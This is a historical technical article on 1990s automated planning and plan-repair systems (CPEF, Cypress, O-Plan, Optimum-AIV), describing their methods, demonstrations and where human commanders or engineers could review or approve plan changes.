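# Continuous planning and human-directed plan repair in CPEF and related systems of the 1990s

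## Automated planning and the air campaign problem in the 1990s

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs which work out, before anyone acts, a set of actions that will reach a stated goal. In continuous planning, the program also monitors the situation while people or machines carry out the plan, and revises the plan when events make it outdated. During the 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA from 1993 to 1996) funded several such systems, most of them for military staffs. One was the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF), which SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, built in 1997 and 1998 to plan air campaigns and keep the plans current. Officers remained responsible for what such a plan ordered, so the designers also had to decide how much of the revision to leave to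 the program.

### A plan as a tree of tasks

CPEF and several related systems made hierarchical plans. A hierarchical planner starts from an objective and breaks it into smaller tasks, level by level, until only actions that someone can carry out remain. It uses stored recipes called operators, each of which gives one way to break down one kind of task and the conditions under which that way applies. Thomas Dean of Brown University described the idea in simple terms in a summary that Swartout printed in *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning* in 1988, where a planner commits to a task A and later commits to doing A by means of subtasks A1 to An.

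*JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000) describes a small example from CPEF's demonstration step by step. The objective in the example is air superiority, meaning enough control of the air to use it for one's own operations while denying the enemy effective use of it.

| Level | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Objective | Achieve air superiority on day 0 of phase I |
| First refinement | Gain defensive air superiority; gain offensive air superiority |
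| Second refinement | Defend against all threats; breach the enemy's air defences; extend air superiority beyond the breach |
| Lower levels | Choose a form of protection for each threatened place, and targets for the breach |
| Bottom | Individual missions, such as a fighter patrol over one airfield |

At many points, more than one operator fits. For example, four operators can defend a threatened place: a patrol overhead, a barrier patrol along the border, a patrol near the bases the threat would come from, or an attack on the threat before it takes off. The planner can choose one itself, or a user can guide the choice with advice, a high-level instruction such as "use barrier patrols against strike aircraft". In the demonstration, the tree had 17 levels and several thousand nodes. After a person had stepped through the first few levels, the program finished the rest in about 30 seconds.

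Each action has preconditions and effects. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the action can start. In Myers's example, docking at an allied port may require transit approval. An effect is a change that the action makes. STRIPS, an influential planner from 1971, described the world as a set of sentences S and gave each action a two lists, an add list A(a) and a delete list D(a). After the action, the description becomes S + A(a) − D(a). An attack on an early-warning radar would delete the sentence "the radar covers this sector" and add "the radar is out of action". By applying these updates in sequence, a program can predict the state of the world after any series of actions and check whether the plan would reach its goal.

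A hierarchical planner can also record which task each step serves, which operator produced it, and which facts that operator relied on. In the first version of the demonstration plan, the branch that defends the aircraft carrier Kennedy held two preconditions and a placeholder action named "Unthreatened" but no mission, because nobody then knew of a threat to the ship. If a report later puts anti-ship missiles within range, the planner can trace the broken condition to that branch and add a patrol there. Edinburgh University's O-Plan planner kept a comparable record, called Goal Structure. Tate, Drabble and Dalton, in *O-Plan* (1996), report that a doctoral project found it valuable both for reacting during execution and for replanning.

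### Generating, monitoring, repairing

The Kennedy example illustrates the differences between four activities that are often all called "planning". Plan generation produces the original tree from the objective. Execution monitoring compares incoming reports with the plan's expected results and assumptions, and so detects the missiles. Plan repair changes the affected part and keeps the rest. Planning from scratch discards the old plan and generates another from the new situation.

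The main argument for repairing a plan was that it limited disruption to work already under way. A new plan may differ from the old one anywhere, including in missions that crews have already begun to prepare, whereas conservative repair changes as little of the original plan as possible. Speed was a lesser argument. In the CPEF demonstration, the repair took about a minute, longer than the automatic part of the original planning.

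Before the 1990s, most planning research dealt only with generating plans. Dean's summary in Swartout attributes this to the main tradition's assumption that a planner could predict the situation in which its plan would be carried out. If the starting state is fully known and the model of each action is accurate, a correct plan needs no supervision. Generating plans was also hard enough to keep researchers occupied. Early programs fixed the order of actions too soon and ran into dead ends. Later programs postponed the ordering, but checking a partially ordered plan could then, in the worst case, take time that grew exponentially with the number of actions.

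The participants at the October 1987 Santa Cruz meeting knew that the assumption failed in the domains their sponsor cared about. In military and medical problems, the exact state of the world and the exact effect of an intervention are usually unknowable. Planning programs had two standard ways to handle this. Some wrote a branch into the plan for every contingency, which works only when there are few contingencies. Others ended the plan in actions that called a quick-reacting routine, which Dean dismissed as leaving the problem to someone else's module. Meanwhile, a second group of researchers had taken the opposite approach, building programs that choose actions based on what they can currently observe. Michael Georgeff of SRI complained that most existing systems were far too committed to their plans and relied too much on models of the environment and too little on the environment itself.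 Dean thought each camp was finally acknowledging that the other's problem was important.

SRI had a program from each camp, and its systems of the 1990s came from joining them.

The planner, SIPE-2, took a starting situation and a set of goals and combined operators into a plan, either automatically or with a person making some of the choices. Its plans could include parallel actions, conditional actions and assignments of scarce resources, and its designers put efficiency on large problems ahead of theoretical neatness. It already had a form of conservative repair when work on CPEF began. People had used it to plan tasks such as moving a mobile robot, handling aircraft on a carrier deck and containing oil spills.

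The executor, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), held a database of current beliefs about the world, a set of goals, a library of procedures that people had written beforehand, and a record of the procedures under way, which its designers called intentions. An interpreter repeatedly matched new facts and goals against the library, selected a procedure that fitted and carried out its steps. It detected any new fact within a bounded time, and the new fact could interrupt whatever was running. Engineers had applied PRS to monitoring the Space Shuttle's thruster system and to naval battle management aboard an E-2C radar aircraft. PRS was quick and good at choosing among ready-made procedures, but SIPE-2, though slow, was better at working out a long combination of actions in advance.

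### How staffs planned an air campaign

The military already had a procedure for planning air campaigns when these researchers took up the problem. A joint force commander runs the whole operation on land, at sea and in the air, and normally appoints a Joint Force Air Component Commander (JFACC) to plan and direct the air part. Under the doctrine that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in November 1994, the first phase of an air plan normally aims to gain air superiority when and where the joint force needs it. CPEF addressed this part of air campaign planning.

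The document that sends aircraft out is the Air Tasking Order, which usually covers 24 hours. According to the US Air Force's *Air Warfare* (2000), it specifies numbers of sorties (single flights by single aircraft), refuelling tracks and times, targets, times over target, ordnance, controlling agencies and radio frequencies. The 1994 doctrine's chapter *Targeting and Tasking for Joint Air Operations* describes six steps that produce and use it:

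1. The joint force commander consults the land, sea and air commanders, gives guidance, and divides the total air effort among purposes such as strategic attack and close support of troops. The JFACC recommends the division; the joint force commander decides it.
2. The JFACC's staff turns the guidance into a prioritised list of targets.
3. Specialists work out aimpoints, weapons and numbers of aircraft for each target, and the staff assembles a master air attack plan.
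4. Once the JFACC has approved that plan, the staff writes the tasking order.
5. Units fly the missions.
6. Commanders and staffs assess the results, which feed the next round of guidance.

The sequence takes 30 to 72 hours from guidance to the start of execution, so staffs work on three orders at once. Crews fly today's order while tomorrow's is in production and the following day's is still in planning. On the doctrine's illustrative 48-hour timeline, a crew that takes off on Wednesday morning is acting on guidance from Monday. Later doctrine, the US Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, gives 44 to 96 hours for developing an order and attributes the length to physical constraints, which faster planning software would not remove: aircraft come from distant airfields, and crews need notice to prepare.

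Changing the plan in the middle of a campaign affects people who are already committed to the old one. Myers points out that pilots and intelligence staff, rather than software, must carry out the plan, that news of what they achieved may arrive late or never, and that redirecting them can cause substantial delay and cost. The contents of the tasking order suggest part of the reason. A new target may require different ordnance, another tanker slot and another time over target, and each of those changes can disrupt somebody else's mission.

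Late requests from the land and sea commanders usually went out as amendments to the order. During execution, a report from a crew in flight or an initial damage assessment could lead the air operations centre to redirect aircraft before launch or in the air. Doctrine set rules for who could authorise this. The joint force commander could give the JFACC authority to redirect joint missions. If a mission had been allotted to support another component, such as the army, the JFACC had to notify that component's commander. If a commander had kept the aircraft for direct support of their own forces, that commander had to approve the change. The JFACC could also delegate the power to redirect to mission commanders on the ground or aboard a control aircraft, provided that the operations centre was told of every redirected mission.

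Commanders were more hesitant in practice than these rules might suggest. *Command in Air War* (Kometer 2005), a study of American air operations from the 1991 Gulf War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, found that they at first resisted getting involved in missions already under way. They changed their minds when some fleeting targets proved impossible to hit without the operations centre.

### The research programmes

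The research programme behind most of the systems was the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative (ARPI), which DARPA ran with the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Cross and Owens (1995), in *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative*, date its formation to 1990, though other accounts give 1989. It ran in three phases to 1998, with some $66 million of research funds. It aimed to produce a new generation of general-purpose tools for planning, scheduling and allocating resources, with military crisis planning as the test domain. Cross and Owens describe a vision of linked planning cells engaged in "continuous concurrent planning". By the time the results volume appeared, Tate (1996), *Advanced Planning Technology*, the research focused less on generating plans. Wilkins and Myers (1996), in that volume's *Asynchronous Dynamic Replanning in a Multiagent Planning Architecture*,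 list monitoring the world and staying responsive during execution as required abilities alongside making the plan.

ARPI tended to build towards "integrated feasibility demonstrations", in which developers joined several research programs into one system and ran it on a military scenario relevant to its prospective users. The first, DART, handled transport for deployments. SRI extended SIPE-2 for the second, on joint military operations, and the fourth used SIPE-2 to generate high-level strategies for air campaigns. Such a demonstration can show that the parts work together on a chosen scenario. It is weak evidence that officers would get better plans, because it doesn't require comparing the system's plans with those a staff would have produced.

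DARPA's JFACC programme, named after the air commander's post, focused on the air campaign itself and continued the practice of demonstrations. It aimed to build a linked set of tools to help the commander's staff develop, execute and adapt plans. SRI's contract for CPEF began in April 1997 and was to last three years, but DARPA ended the initial programme in December 1998. SRI demonstrated a first version in December 1997, which Myers calls "somewhat shallow and brittle", and a fuller one in June 1998. She also says that CPEF covered only a small part of the full problem, so its planning time of under a minute is not directly comparable with the two or three days of the human planning cycle.

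Doctrine had settled, for human staffs, who decides that a plan must change during execution, who chooses how to change it, and who accepts the result. Adding a planning program to this procedure reopens those questions, and designers started from different answers. Tate and colleagues had the system represent authority explicitly, so that a commander could release some phases of a plan for execution and hold others back for approval. Myers wrote that automated tools would never completely replace high-level human decision making, yet CPEF could run with no human direction, and its users chose how much to intervene.

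## Cypress: an executor that decided for itself when to replan

SRI built Cypress between 1990 and 1993, with ARPI funding, to connect its planner, SIPE-2, to its executor, PRS. SIPE-2 generated the plan, and PRS carried it out, detected when it had failed and requested a new one. Users could shape the plan in detail before execution began, but after that the software could replace it without anyone's approval.

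The project's final report, *Planning in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Wilkins, Myers and colleagues, 1994), describes this as the first time the two programs had worked on the same problem. The programs represented actions differently, so SRI first had to give them a common representation.

### Act, the shared language

The two forms differed because SIPE-2 and PRS did different jobs. SIPE-2 has to predict every fact that matters to the plan, whereas PRS can use sensors to check one. SIPE-2 can wait to fix a draft plan that violates one of its own requirements, but PRS needs a response ready when a requirement fails during execution, because the failure has happened in the real world.

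SRI's shared language, Act, covers both jobs with one kind of entry, which SRI also called an Act. Each has a cue (the goal or event that calls for it), preconditions, the resources it needs and a plot, which is a network of steps that can run in sequence or in parallel. Keywords state what to do about the condition named in each step:

| Keyword | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Test | Check that the condition is true, without acting to make it true |
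| Achieve | Make it true by any available means |
| Achieve-By | Make it true by one of the methods named |
| Wait-Until | Wait for another process or unit to make it true |
| Require-Until | Keep it true until a second condition holds |
| Conclude | Record a further effect of the step |

One Act from SRI's military demonstration posts a lookout in dangerous terrain. It requires a fighter aircraft and applies only when the land sector is under "code red". The plot first moves the fighter into the air sector above, then sets up air cover, and finally moves the lookout unit to its vantage point. A Require-Until condition requires the air cover to stay in place until the lookout is established. When using this Act, SIPE-2 would adjust its draft plan to avoid any gap in the cover, while PRS would respond to a gap during execution by searching for another Act that dealt with it.

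Translation programs converted Acts into the internal formats of SIPE-2 and PRS. They also converted finished SIPE-2 plans into Acts, so PRS received a whole plan as one large Act. Wilkins and Myers (1995), in *A Common Knowledge Representation for Plan Generation and Reactive Execution*, describe the language as an interlingua, an intermediate language for planning and reactive control. *PROSKILL* (2024), a paper on a programming language for robots, is more critical, stating that the common model "remains mostly syntactic" because each program picks out the parts it needs. Some details in the 1994 report support this; for example, an Act could contain time constraints, but the translation for PRS ignored them.

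SIPE-2 planned down to a level of detail that the domain's programmers had fixed in advance, and PRS filled in the rest during execution. In the demonstration, SIPE-2 stopped at tasks such as establishing ground patrols. PRS then broke each patrol down into building a camp, securing it and posting a lookout, and chose the type of lookout according to the danger at the time. Wilkins and colleagues thought it unreasonable to plan such details ahead in a situation that was bound to change.

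### What counted as a failure

PRS used stored procedures to handle most problems below the level of the plan, without notifying SIPE-2. In the demonstration, for example, a naval patrol has to keep ship-to-shore communications open throughout. When the demonstrator deletes the fact that they are open, PRS runs a procedure that SRI wrote specifically to restore them. Such a procedure does not predict its effects on the rest of the operation, so Wilkins and colleagues wanted the planner to handle failures that called for a change of strategy.

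PRS requested a new plan only if the failure occurred at the top level, that is, in the Act that SIPE-2 had produced. In addition, the failure had to involve one of two kinds of goal:

- A Test goal failed when PRS could not establish that the condition was true.
- An Achieve goal failed when the condition did not hold and PRS had no Act available that could bring it about.

A failed attempt at an Achieve goal therefore did not trigger replanning as long as PRS had another Act to try. Resource shortages and failed Require-Until conditions did not trigger it either. The rule also did not cover cases where a commander thought the plan inadequate while all its goals were still succeeding.

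### From a failed goal to a merged plan

SIPE-2 acted as a server during execution, which means that it replanned only when PRS sent a request. PRS could run several agents at once, each with its own database. In the demonstration one agent executed the plan, and a second, named Replanner, handled all communication with SIPE-2 so that the first could keep working. A revision went through five steps:

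1. The executing agent detects a failure that meets the trigger rule. It sends Replanner the plan, the failed goal, an identifier for the episode and the execution front, which is a list of the last steps completed on each parallel branch.
2. Replanner forwards the request to SIPE-2 with a description of the current state of the world. SIPE-2 does not follow events itself, and without the description it would plan for the original situation. Meanwhile, the executing agent continues with every branch that the failure does not affect.
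3. SIPE-2 revises the plan and compiles a "node map", a partial list of correspondences between steps in the old plan and steps in the new one.
4. SIPE-2 translates the new plan into an Act and returns it, with the node map, through Replanner.
5. The executing agent merges the new plan with the activities it already has under way.

If SIPE-2 could not find a new plan, the executing agent stopped carrying out the old one.

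Wilkins and colleagues call this asynchronous replanning. In synchronous replanning, execution halts until the new plan is ready, which they considered infeasible in a military operation. Wilkins and Myers write in *Integrating Planning and Reactive Control* that earlier systems that replanned during execution either did so synchronously or made only local changes to the executor's rules. As far as they knew, Cypress was the first to modify a complex parallel plan at run time and adapt execution to the modified plan.

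Step 3 required a change to SIPE-2. When an action fails for a reason that the planner's model does not include, all the action's preconditions still appear true, so SIPE-2 would probably return the plan that had just failed. SRI therefore added an option that barred the operator that had put the failed action into the plan, which forced SIPE-2 to find a different method. However, this option ruled out a method without identifying what had gone wrong, even if the cause was bad luck that would not recur.

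Merging was harder because PRS kept executing the old plan while SIPE-2 revised it. SIPE-2 worked from the execution front at the moment of failure. By the time the new plan arrived, PRS might have finished several more steps and begun others, including some that the new plan changed or dropped.

The node map dealt with this by pairing each step of the old plan that SIPE-2 had changed or removed, and that PRS might by then be executing, with a step in the new plan. It omitted steps before the execution front, which PRS had completed, and steps after the failed action, which PRS could not have reached. When the new plan arrived, PRS compared its current activities with the map. If an activity's step was in the map, PRS abandoned the activity and resumed at the paired step in the new plan. Otherwise, the activity continued.

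Suppose supplies are on their way to an air base when the aircraft bound for the same base lose permission to use it. PRS keeps the supplies moving because nothing on their branch has failed. If the new plan uses a different base, the node map pairs the old shipment with the start of a new one, and PRS resumes execution there. The time the supplies spent traveling to the old base is lost.

To switch plans, PRS had to alter the data structures that tracked its current activities, which required SRI to write a number of complex routines. This let work common to both plans continue undisturbed.

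Researchers still use the basic idea. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that continues with unaffected actions while a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, plans a correction. This more cautious design avoids part of the merging problem by holding back any pending action that could conflict with an object or area reserved for the correction. If an action the robot does carry out fails in the meantime, the robot discards the correction and plans for the new failure next.

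### Transit approval withdrawn

SRI demonstrated the whole loop on a show of force meant to deter an enemy. The domain was large for its time, with about 100 operators, 500 objects and 2,200 initial facts. A finished plan contained roughly 200 primitive actions, which SIPE-2 did not break down further. Military planners at US Central Command and the Armed Forces Staff College validated the representations and the plans.

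Two of the plan's four parallel branches use ground forces, one uses naval forces and one uses air forces. The air branch moves aircraft among several bases that each require transit approval, and all the approvals are in place when SIPE-2 generates the plan. Shortly after execution begins, the demonstrator deletes the approval for Rota naval station from the executing agent's database.

PRS continues with all four branches until the air branch reaches a Test for the missing approval. The Test is part of the top-level plan, so its failure meets the trigger rule, and Replanner sends SIPE-2 a request. The ground and naval branches continue while SIPE-2 finds another way to mobilise the air forces, using bases that still have approval. PRS then merges the new plan and continues to the end. With replanning switched off, execution would have failed completely at the Test.

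Unlike a stored repair procedure, SIPE-2 checks how the new mobilisation would affect later parts of the plan, but it can check only the consequences that its operators describe. If the host country's reason for withdrawing approval also made the other bases doubtful, SIPE-2 would account for this only if someone had included it in the model.

The demonstration is good evidence that the loop worked from end to end on a complicated plan. It is limited evidence of how Cypress would handle real surprises, since SRI chose the failure and the demonstrator caused it by deleting a fact. *Planning and Reacting in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments* (Wilkins, Myers and colleagues, 1995) also lists real-time tracking and fault diagnosis among the system's applications. But Wilkins and Myers say that only the military application used all of Cypress's components, and that the Space Shuttle work used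 PRS alone.

### Where people could intervene

Before execution, users could take SIPE-2 through the plan one level at a time, choosing the operator for a task or the army unit to send. When the choice of unit depended on uncertain reports about friendly and enemy forces, another SRI program, Gister-CL, could analyse the evidence and recommend one. Users could also let SIPE-2 finish the plan automatically at any point, then edit the result by hand in a graphical editor before PRS executed it.

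During execution, the user could follow the steps on screen, pause and resume PRS, and add or delete facts. A software setting turned replanning on or off. When replanning was on, the loop that Wilkins and colleagues describe had no approval step. The new plan went from SIPE-2 through Replanner to the executing agent, which merged it. A window on the planner's machine documented the replanning, and the display switched to the new plan after the merge. According to the demonstration instructions, anyone who wants to examine the new plan should press "pause" at this stage, when the plan is already in force.

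In the naval patrol, the demonstrator did have to click "ok" before PRS could repair the communications. But PRS waited for the same kind of click on ordinary steps such as securing a sea sector, so the click probably stood in for a report from the field rather than a review of the repair.

Replanning may also have risked undoing a user's earlier edits. The graphical editor changed the Act version of a plan, but to revise the plan SIPE-2 needed its own internal record of how it had derived it, which the Act version did not include. The instructions for the replanning demonstration contain no step for passing edits back to SIPE-2, so a revision could presumably have restored something an officer had deliberately changed.

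### Failures met only when they arrived

The Rota example shows the chief limit that Wilkins and colleagues acknowledged. The executing agent's database reflected the loss of approval as soon as the demonstrator deleted the fact, but PRS requested a new plan only when the air branch reached the Test. SIPE-2 could have reasoned forward and found the problem earlier, but PRS updated SIPE-2's model of the world only when it requested a replan, after the failure had happened. The designers proposed sending regular updates so that SIPE-2 could anticipate failures. In an air campaign, earlier warning would have given staff more time to arrange another base before crews were committed.

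They also wanted SIPE-2 to send PRS its changes while still working on them, so that PRS could avoid starting steps that the new plan would remove, such as the shipment to the abandoned base. Resource shortages and broken Require-Until conditions were other candidates for the trigger rule.

In 1996 Wilkins and Myers planned to use Cypress's technology in a new Multiagent Planning Architecture, meant for large problems that human and computer experts in different places would solve together. CPEF drew on parts of that architecture and kept SIPE-2 and PRS, but Myers added an explicit layer to manage the whole process, including the decision to start a repair.

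## O-Plan and Optimum-AIV: repair by the program and repair by engineers

O-Plan and Optimum-AIV both grew out of planning research at Edinburgh University, but they divided the work of repair differently. Optimum-AIV, a tool for the European Space Agency (ESA), found the inconsistencies in a disrupted plan and left engineers to fix them. O-Plan, Edinburgh's own planner, computed the repair itself. Both used hierarchical plans and methods descended from Nonlin, an Edinburgh planner of the 1970s, and both recorded why each step was in the plan, so the planning methods did not determine who made the repairs.

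### Repair by engineers

AIV is the assembly, integration and verification of spacecraft. Engineers build units into subsystems and subsystems into a complete craft, testing the result at each stage. ESA commissioned a planning tool for this work from a consortium of Danish and French companies and Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI). *OPTIMUM-AIV* (Arentoft, Parrod and colleagues, 1991) described the design some months before the tool was due.

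Spacecraft teams preferred repairing a plan to planning from scratch because they had made commitments to outsiders. They had booked expensive test facilities that other projects also used, and had agreed dates with suppliers.

Some disruptions, such as late deliveries, could happen in any project. Failed tests were a special case, because engineers expect some tests to fail and often know beforehand how they would respond. The tool could store such a response as a subplan. The designers expected users to write most of these subplans during a project.

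The size of a repair depended on how far the disruption spread. Sometimes engineers only had to move a few start times or use a substitute resource. If the substitute was already booked for another activity, the change spread through the schedule. In the worst case, no schedule could fit the remaining activities, and the engineers had to change the plan's logic, meaning which activities it contained and their order.

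Arentoft and colleagues ruled out full automation because plan repair was still a research problem. They also assumed that engineers were "quite capable" of solving the problems themselves, and would use the tool to work faster, compare options and make sure they forgot nothing. A repair went roughly like this:

1. Engineers enter the progress of the work.
2. The tool compares it with the schedule and identifies the activities that no longer fit.
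3. The tool displays relevant information, such as alternatives that the planners had passed over, constraints they could relax and activities they could bring forward.
4. The engineers change the plan.
5. The tool checks whether the changed plan is consistent.

For the last step, the tool went through the plan from the beginning, applying the effects of each activity and checking the result against the preconditions of the next. If a test required two modules to be connected, for example, and an engineer moved the connecting job to after the test, the tool would report the unmet precondition. The engineer could then restore the old order, add another activity that connects the modules, or edit the precondition. Editing the precondition meant deciding that the test could do without the connection, an engineering judgement that the tool could not check.

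The tool did automate much of the timing. In *Optimum-AIV, A Planning Tool for Spacecraft AIV*, Parrod and Valera describe an automatic mode that followed strategies set by the user to shift activities when they competed for resources. A user who disliked the result could go back to the point where it departed from what they wanted and continue by hand.

### Use on Ariane 4

Parrod and Valera's 1993 article reported that the manufacturer Matra-Marconi Space was using Optimum-AIV to plan production of the vehicle equipment bays of the Ariane 4 rocket. Several bays could be in production at once, competing for staff and parts. AIAI added that these plans frequently needed updating because equipment was unavailable or tests had failed. These disruptions arose in real production, whereas SRI had chosen the failure in the Cypress demonstration.

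The reports are much weaker evidence about repair. Matra-Marconi, where Parrod worked, had helped to build the tool. Later accounts, including Tate (1996) in *Responsive Planning and Scheduling Using AI Planning Techniques*, repeat the 1993 article without adding new observations. According to that article, the Ariane team chose the tool because it could describe many kinds of constraint, helped to resolve resource conflicts, let managers compare scenarios on screen, and handled scheduling and equipment allocation together. None of these reasons concerns changing a plan's logic after a failed test.

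Parrod and Valera also call the current uses pilot projects, meant to gather feedback from users. They give no count of repairs, no example of a stored recovery plan in use and no comparison with the team's earlier methods. The Ariane work therefore shows that a production team thought the tool worth using for scheduling, but not that engineers repaired plans better with it than without it, or better than a program would have.

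### Three agents and two tables

O-Plan had a more ambitious aim. Its designers wanted one architecture to cover giving a task, planning it and carrying it out. Tate, Drabble and Dalton (1995), in *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling*, the final report of a three-year ARPI contract, describe three agents that can run at the same time:

- The task assigner is where a user states what the plan must achieve.
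- The planner turns the task into a plan.
- The executor carries out the plan, using a more detailed model of local conditions.

The agents were to exchange plan fragments called plan patches. Each patch came with a list of its unresolved problems and the points where it should join the receiving agent's plan. The first, simple executor sent out actions and received fault reports. Glen Reece, a doctoral student, built a more capable one that could modify plans itself, but in the main repair demonstration the planner made the changes.

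The planner kept an agenda of unresolved issues, such as a task it had not yet broken down. It repeatedly picked an issue and ran the routine for that kind of issue. Repair used the same loop, with a failed dependency becoming another issue on the agenda.

O-Plan uses two tables to determine what a failure would affect. Both refer to the beginning or end of an action, because a precondition may apply at one and an effect may appear at the other. The last column gives the example of checking a truck before it goes to collect people.

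| Table | Form of an entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Table of Multiple Effects (TOME) | p = v at n: fact p takes value v at point n | Truck 1's engine = working, at the end of the check |
| Goal Structure Table (GOST) | p = v at e from c: point e needs the fact, and point c supplies it | Truck 1's engine = working, at the start of the trip, from the end of the check |

The supplying point c is called a contributor, and an entry can list more than one. The fact is protected between c and e, so anything that makes it false in that interval breaks the dependency.

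### When an action fails

An execution failure, in O-Plan's terms, is an action that ends without producing all its expected effects. The planner then went through these steps:

1. It marks that end of the action as executed and deletes the missing effects from the effects table.
2. It searches the dependency table for anything that relied on them. If nothing did, it ignores the failure.
3. For each dependency affected, it checks whether another listed contributor is still valid. If so, it removes the failed one from the entry and makes no other change.
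4. If no contributor remains, it adds an issue to the agenda. It also identifies the "neck point", which comes after everything already executed and before everything still waiting. Where several parallel branches are under way, it inserts a dummy step to join them there.
5. To resolve the issue, it looks for another step in the plan that could supply the fact. If it finds none, it adds new actions, a repair plan, after the neck point.
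6. It resumes execution. It also adjusts its record of untried choices, so that if planning later reaches a dead end it cannot go back to a choice made before the repair.

When a fact must stay true over a whole interval, O-Plan inserts a dummy "delivery point" before all the remaining steps in the interval and restores the fact there, which avoids leaving a gap in the protection.

Cypress requested a new plan only when execution reached a goal that had failed. O-Plan searched all the future dependencies as soon as a report came in. If someone had told it that Rota's transit approval was gone, it could have found the threatened part of the air movement at once. However, the search finds only dependencies recorded in the tables. Step 2 discards any failure that affects no recorded dependency, so O-Plan could miss a serious problem if the model omitted a precondition.

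O-Plan also avoided much of the merging that was so laborious in Cypress. The last agenda entry restarted execution after the fixes, so new actions apparently waited for the repair. Drabble, Dalton and Tate state in *Repairing Plans On-the-fly* that this approach assumes execution is slow enough, relative to the planner, that the planner's model does not go badly out of date. That seems reasonable for trucks on an island, but it would be harder to guarantee in an air campaign.

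### When something else happens

A landslide isn't a failed action, but it can still ruin a plan. O-Plan received such an event as a time, a name and a list of effects, for instance that the road between two towns is now closed. The planner handled it as follows:

1. It adds the event to the plan as a step that has already happened, after everything executed and before everything still to come.
2. It removes contributors that the event has cancelled. A contributor goes if it has already been executed, the step that needs it has not, and the event contradicts the fact it supplied.
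3. It adds an issue for each dependency left without a contributor, using the end of the event as the neck point.
4. It enters the event's own effects in the effects table.
5. If anything was broken, it makes the fixes and then resumes execution.

The order of the middle steps matters because, if O-Plan entered the closed road first, the component that managed the tables might try to preserve the old dependencies against it. O-Plan also kept the event in the plan even when the event broke nothing, because a closed road that no current trip uses may still rule out a route in a later repair.

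### A broken-down truck on Pacifica

Edinburgh demonstrated both procedures in 1995 on an evacuation of civilians from Pacifica, a fictional island that ARPI researchers used as a shared test case. Trucks and helicopters collect people from outlying towns and take them to the airport at Delta. The model had 12 operators, which O-Plan calls schemas. The plans averaged 20 actions, and O-Plan took 40 to 60 seconds to generate each plan.

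Suppose the check on truck 1 ends with a report that the engine is not working. O-Plan deletes "engine working" from the effects table and finds that the trip to collect evacuees depends on it. The check was the only contributor, so the dependency is broken and O-Plan adds an issue to its agenda. Because nothing else in the plan will make that engine work, O-Plan has to bring in a repair plan after the neck point. It leaves the rest of the evacuation plan unchanged unless the repair affects it.

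The demonstration used four repair plans:

| Failure | Repair | What happens to truck and evacuees |
|---|---|---|
| Blown engine | A crew comes from Delta with a tow truck | The evacuees stay with the truck while the crew tows it to Delta |
| Blown engine, too little time to tow | A helicopter collects the evacuees | They fly to Delta and the truck is abandoned |
| Blown engine, too little time to tow | Another truck collects the evacuees | They continue to Delta by road |
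| Blown tyre | The driver fixes it at the roadside | The trip is late by a fixed amount |

Tate and colleagues describe these responses as pre-assembled. People had worked out beforehand what to do about a blown engine, much as Optimum-AIV's users could store a response to a failed test. O-Plan itself found the part of the plan under threat and fitted the response into it.

The tow truck suits the algorithm better than the helicopter because towing leads to a repaired engine, the condition the plan had lost. The helicopter does not repair the engine, so the helicopter plan presumably supplied some other condition that the evacuation needed, such as the evacuees' arrival at Delta. The choice can also matter beyond the repair, since a helicopter sent to a stranded truck is not available to another town.

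In the demonstration, the people in charge could also add another group of evacuees while the plan was running. Tate and colleagues say they kept the example small so that viewers could follow it. They give the time O-Plan took to generate plans, but no times for repairs and no comparison with planning from scratch. Drabble and colleagues say the methods repaired a failure with minimum impact on the rest of the plan. The early steps leave the plan unchanged when they can, but once O-Plan has to add actions, no step in the published algorithm compares possible repairs to find the one that changes the plan least.

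### What a person could authorise

The repair algorithm contains no step at which a person approves the result. Control was supposed to come from the task assigner, through permissions given in advance. Tate (1993), in *Authority Management*, proposed attaching them to three features of a plan:

- An option is one alternative plan for a task, with its own requirements and assumptions.
- A phase is a part of the task, such as mobilising or deploying the forces.
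- A level is a degree of detail.

The planner would work on each phase down to the authorised level, then stop until someone authorised more. Permission to execute would be separate, but also phase by phase. A commander could, for example, ask for a detailed plan of the whole evacuation but allow only mobilisation to begin.

Tate modelled this on the orders the US Joint Chiefs of Staff use to release a crisis plan. In Tate's simplified version, a concept plan goes down to level 3, where planners choose forces and destinations. An operation plan goes down to level 6, which includes detailed movements by air and sea.

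| Order | Planning allowed | Execution allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Concept plan | None |
| Planning | Operation plan | None |
| Alert | Operation plan | Mobilisation |
| Execute | Operation plan | All phases |

Tate justified limits on planning by arguing that news of a decision to plan can affect a crisis even if nobody carries out the plan. For example, an opponent who learns that a plan exists may back down.

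Edinburgh had implemented little of this by the end of the contract in 1995. A user could tell O-Plan through a simple menu when to plan a task and when to execute the plan. The menu displayed the current permissions as "plan(all=inf), execute(all=no)", meaning that O-Plan could plan every phase to any depth but could not execute anything. The notation could represent separate phases, but Tate and colleagues say O-Plan would support control by phase and level in future, so a commander could not yet release one phase and hold back another. *O-Plan Project Evaluation Experiments and Results*, by Drabble, Tate and Dalton, lists the explicit representation of authority among the features examined, but none of the experiments it names focuses on it.

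Even under the full design, a phase stays authorised after a repair changes its contents, because permission is tied to the phase. If a commander authorises an evacuation by truck and O-Plan later substitutes a helicopter, the permission still holds, although the commander has never seen the new version. Tate allowed the task assigner to change permissions at any time, but the proposal has no rule that a repair must suspend them.

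### Choices a user could keep

Users had more control over how O-Plan built a plan. In a 1994 paper on mixed-initiative planning, where either the person or the program can take the next step, Tate wrote that neither should be "in charge" as far as the architecture was concerned. The architecture treated the user as one more component that could work on the agenda. People would still normally set tasks and compare options, and the program would work out detailed consequences for time and resources.

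Drabble and Tate (1995), in *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, describe what actually worked. A user could set each of three kinds of decision to "ask" or "auto":

- which method to use for a task, such as truck or helicopter;
- which particular object to use, such as truck 1 or truck 2;
- which earlier alternative to return to when the current plan reaches a dead end.

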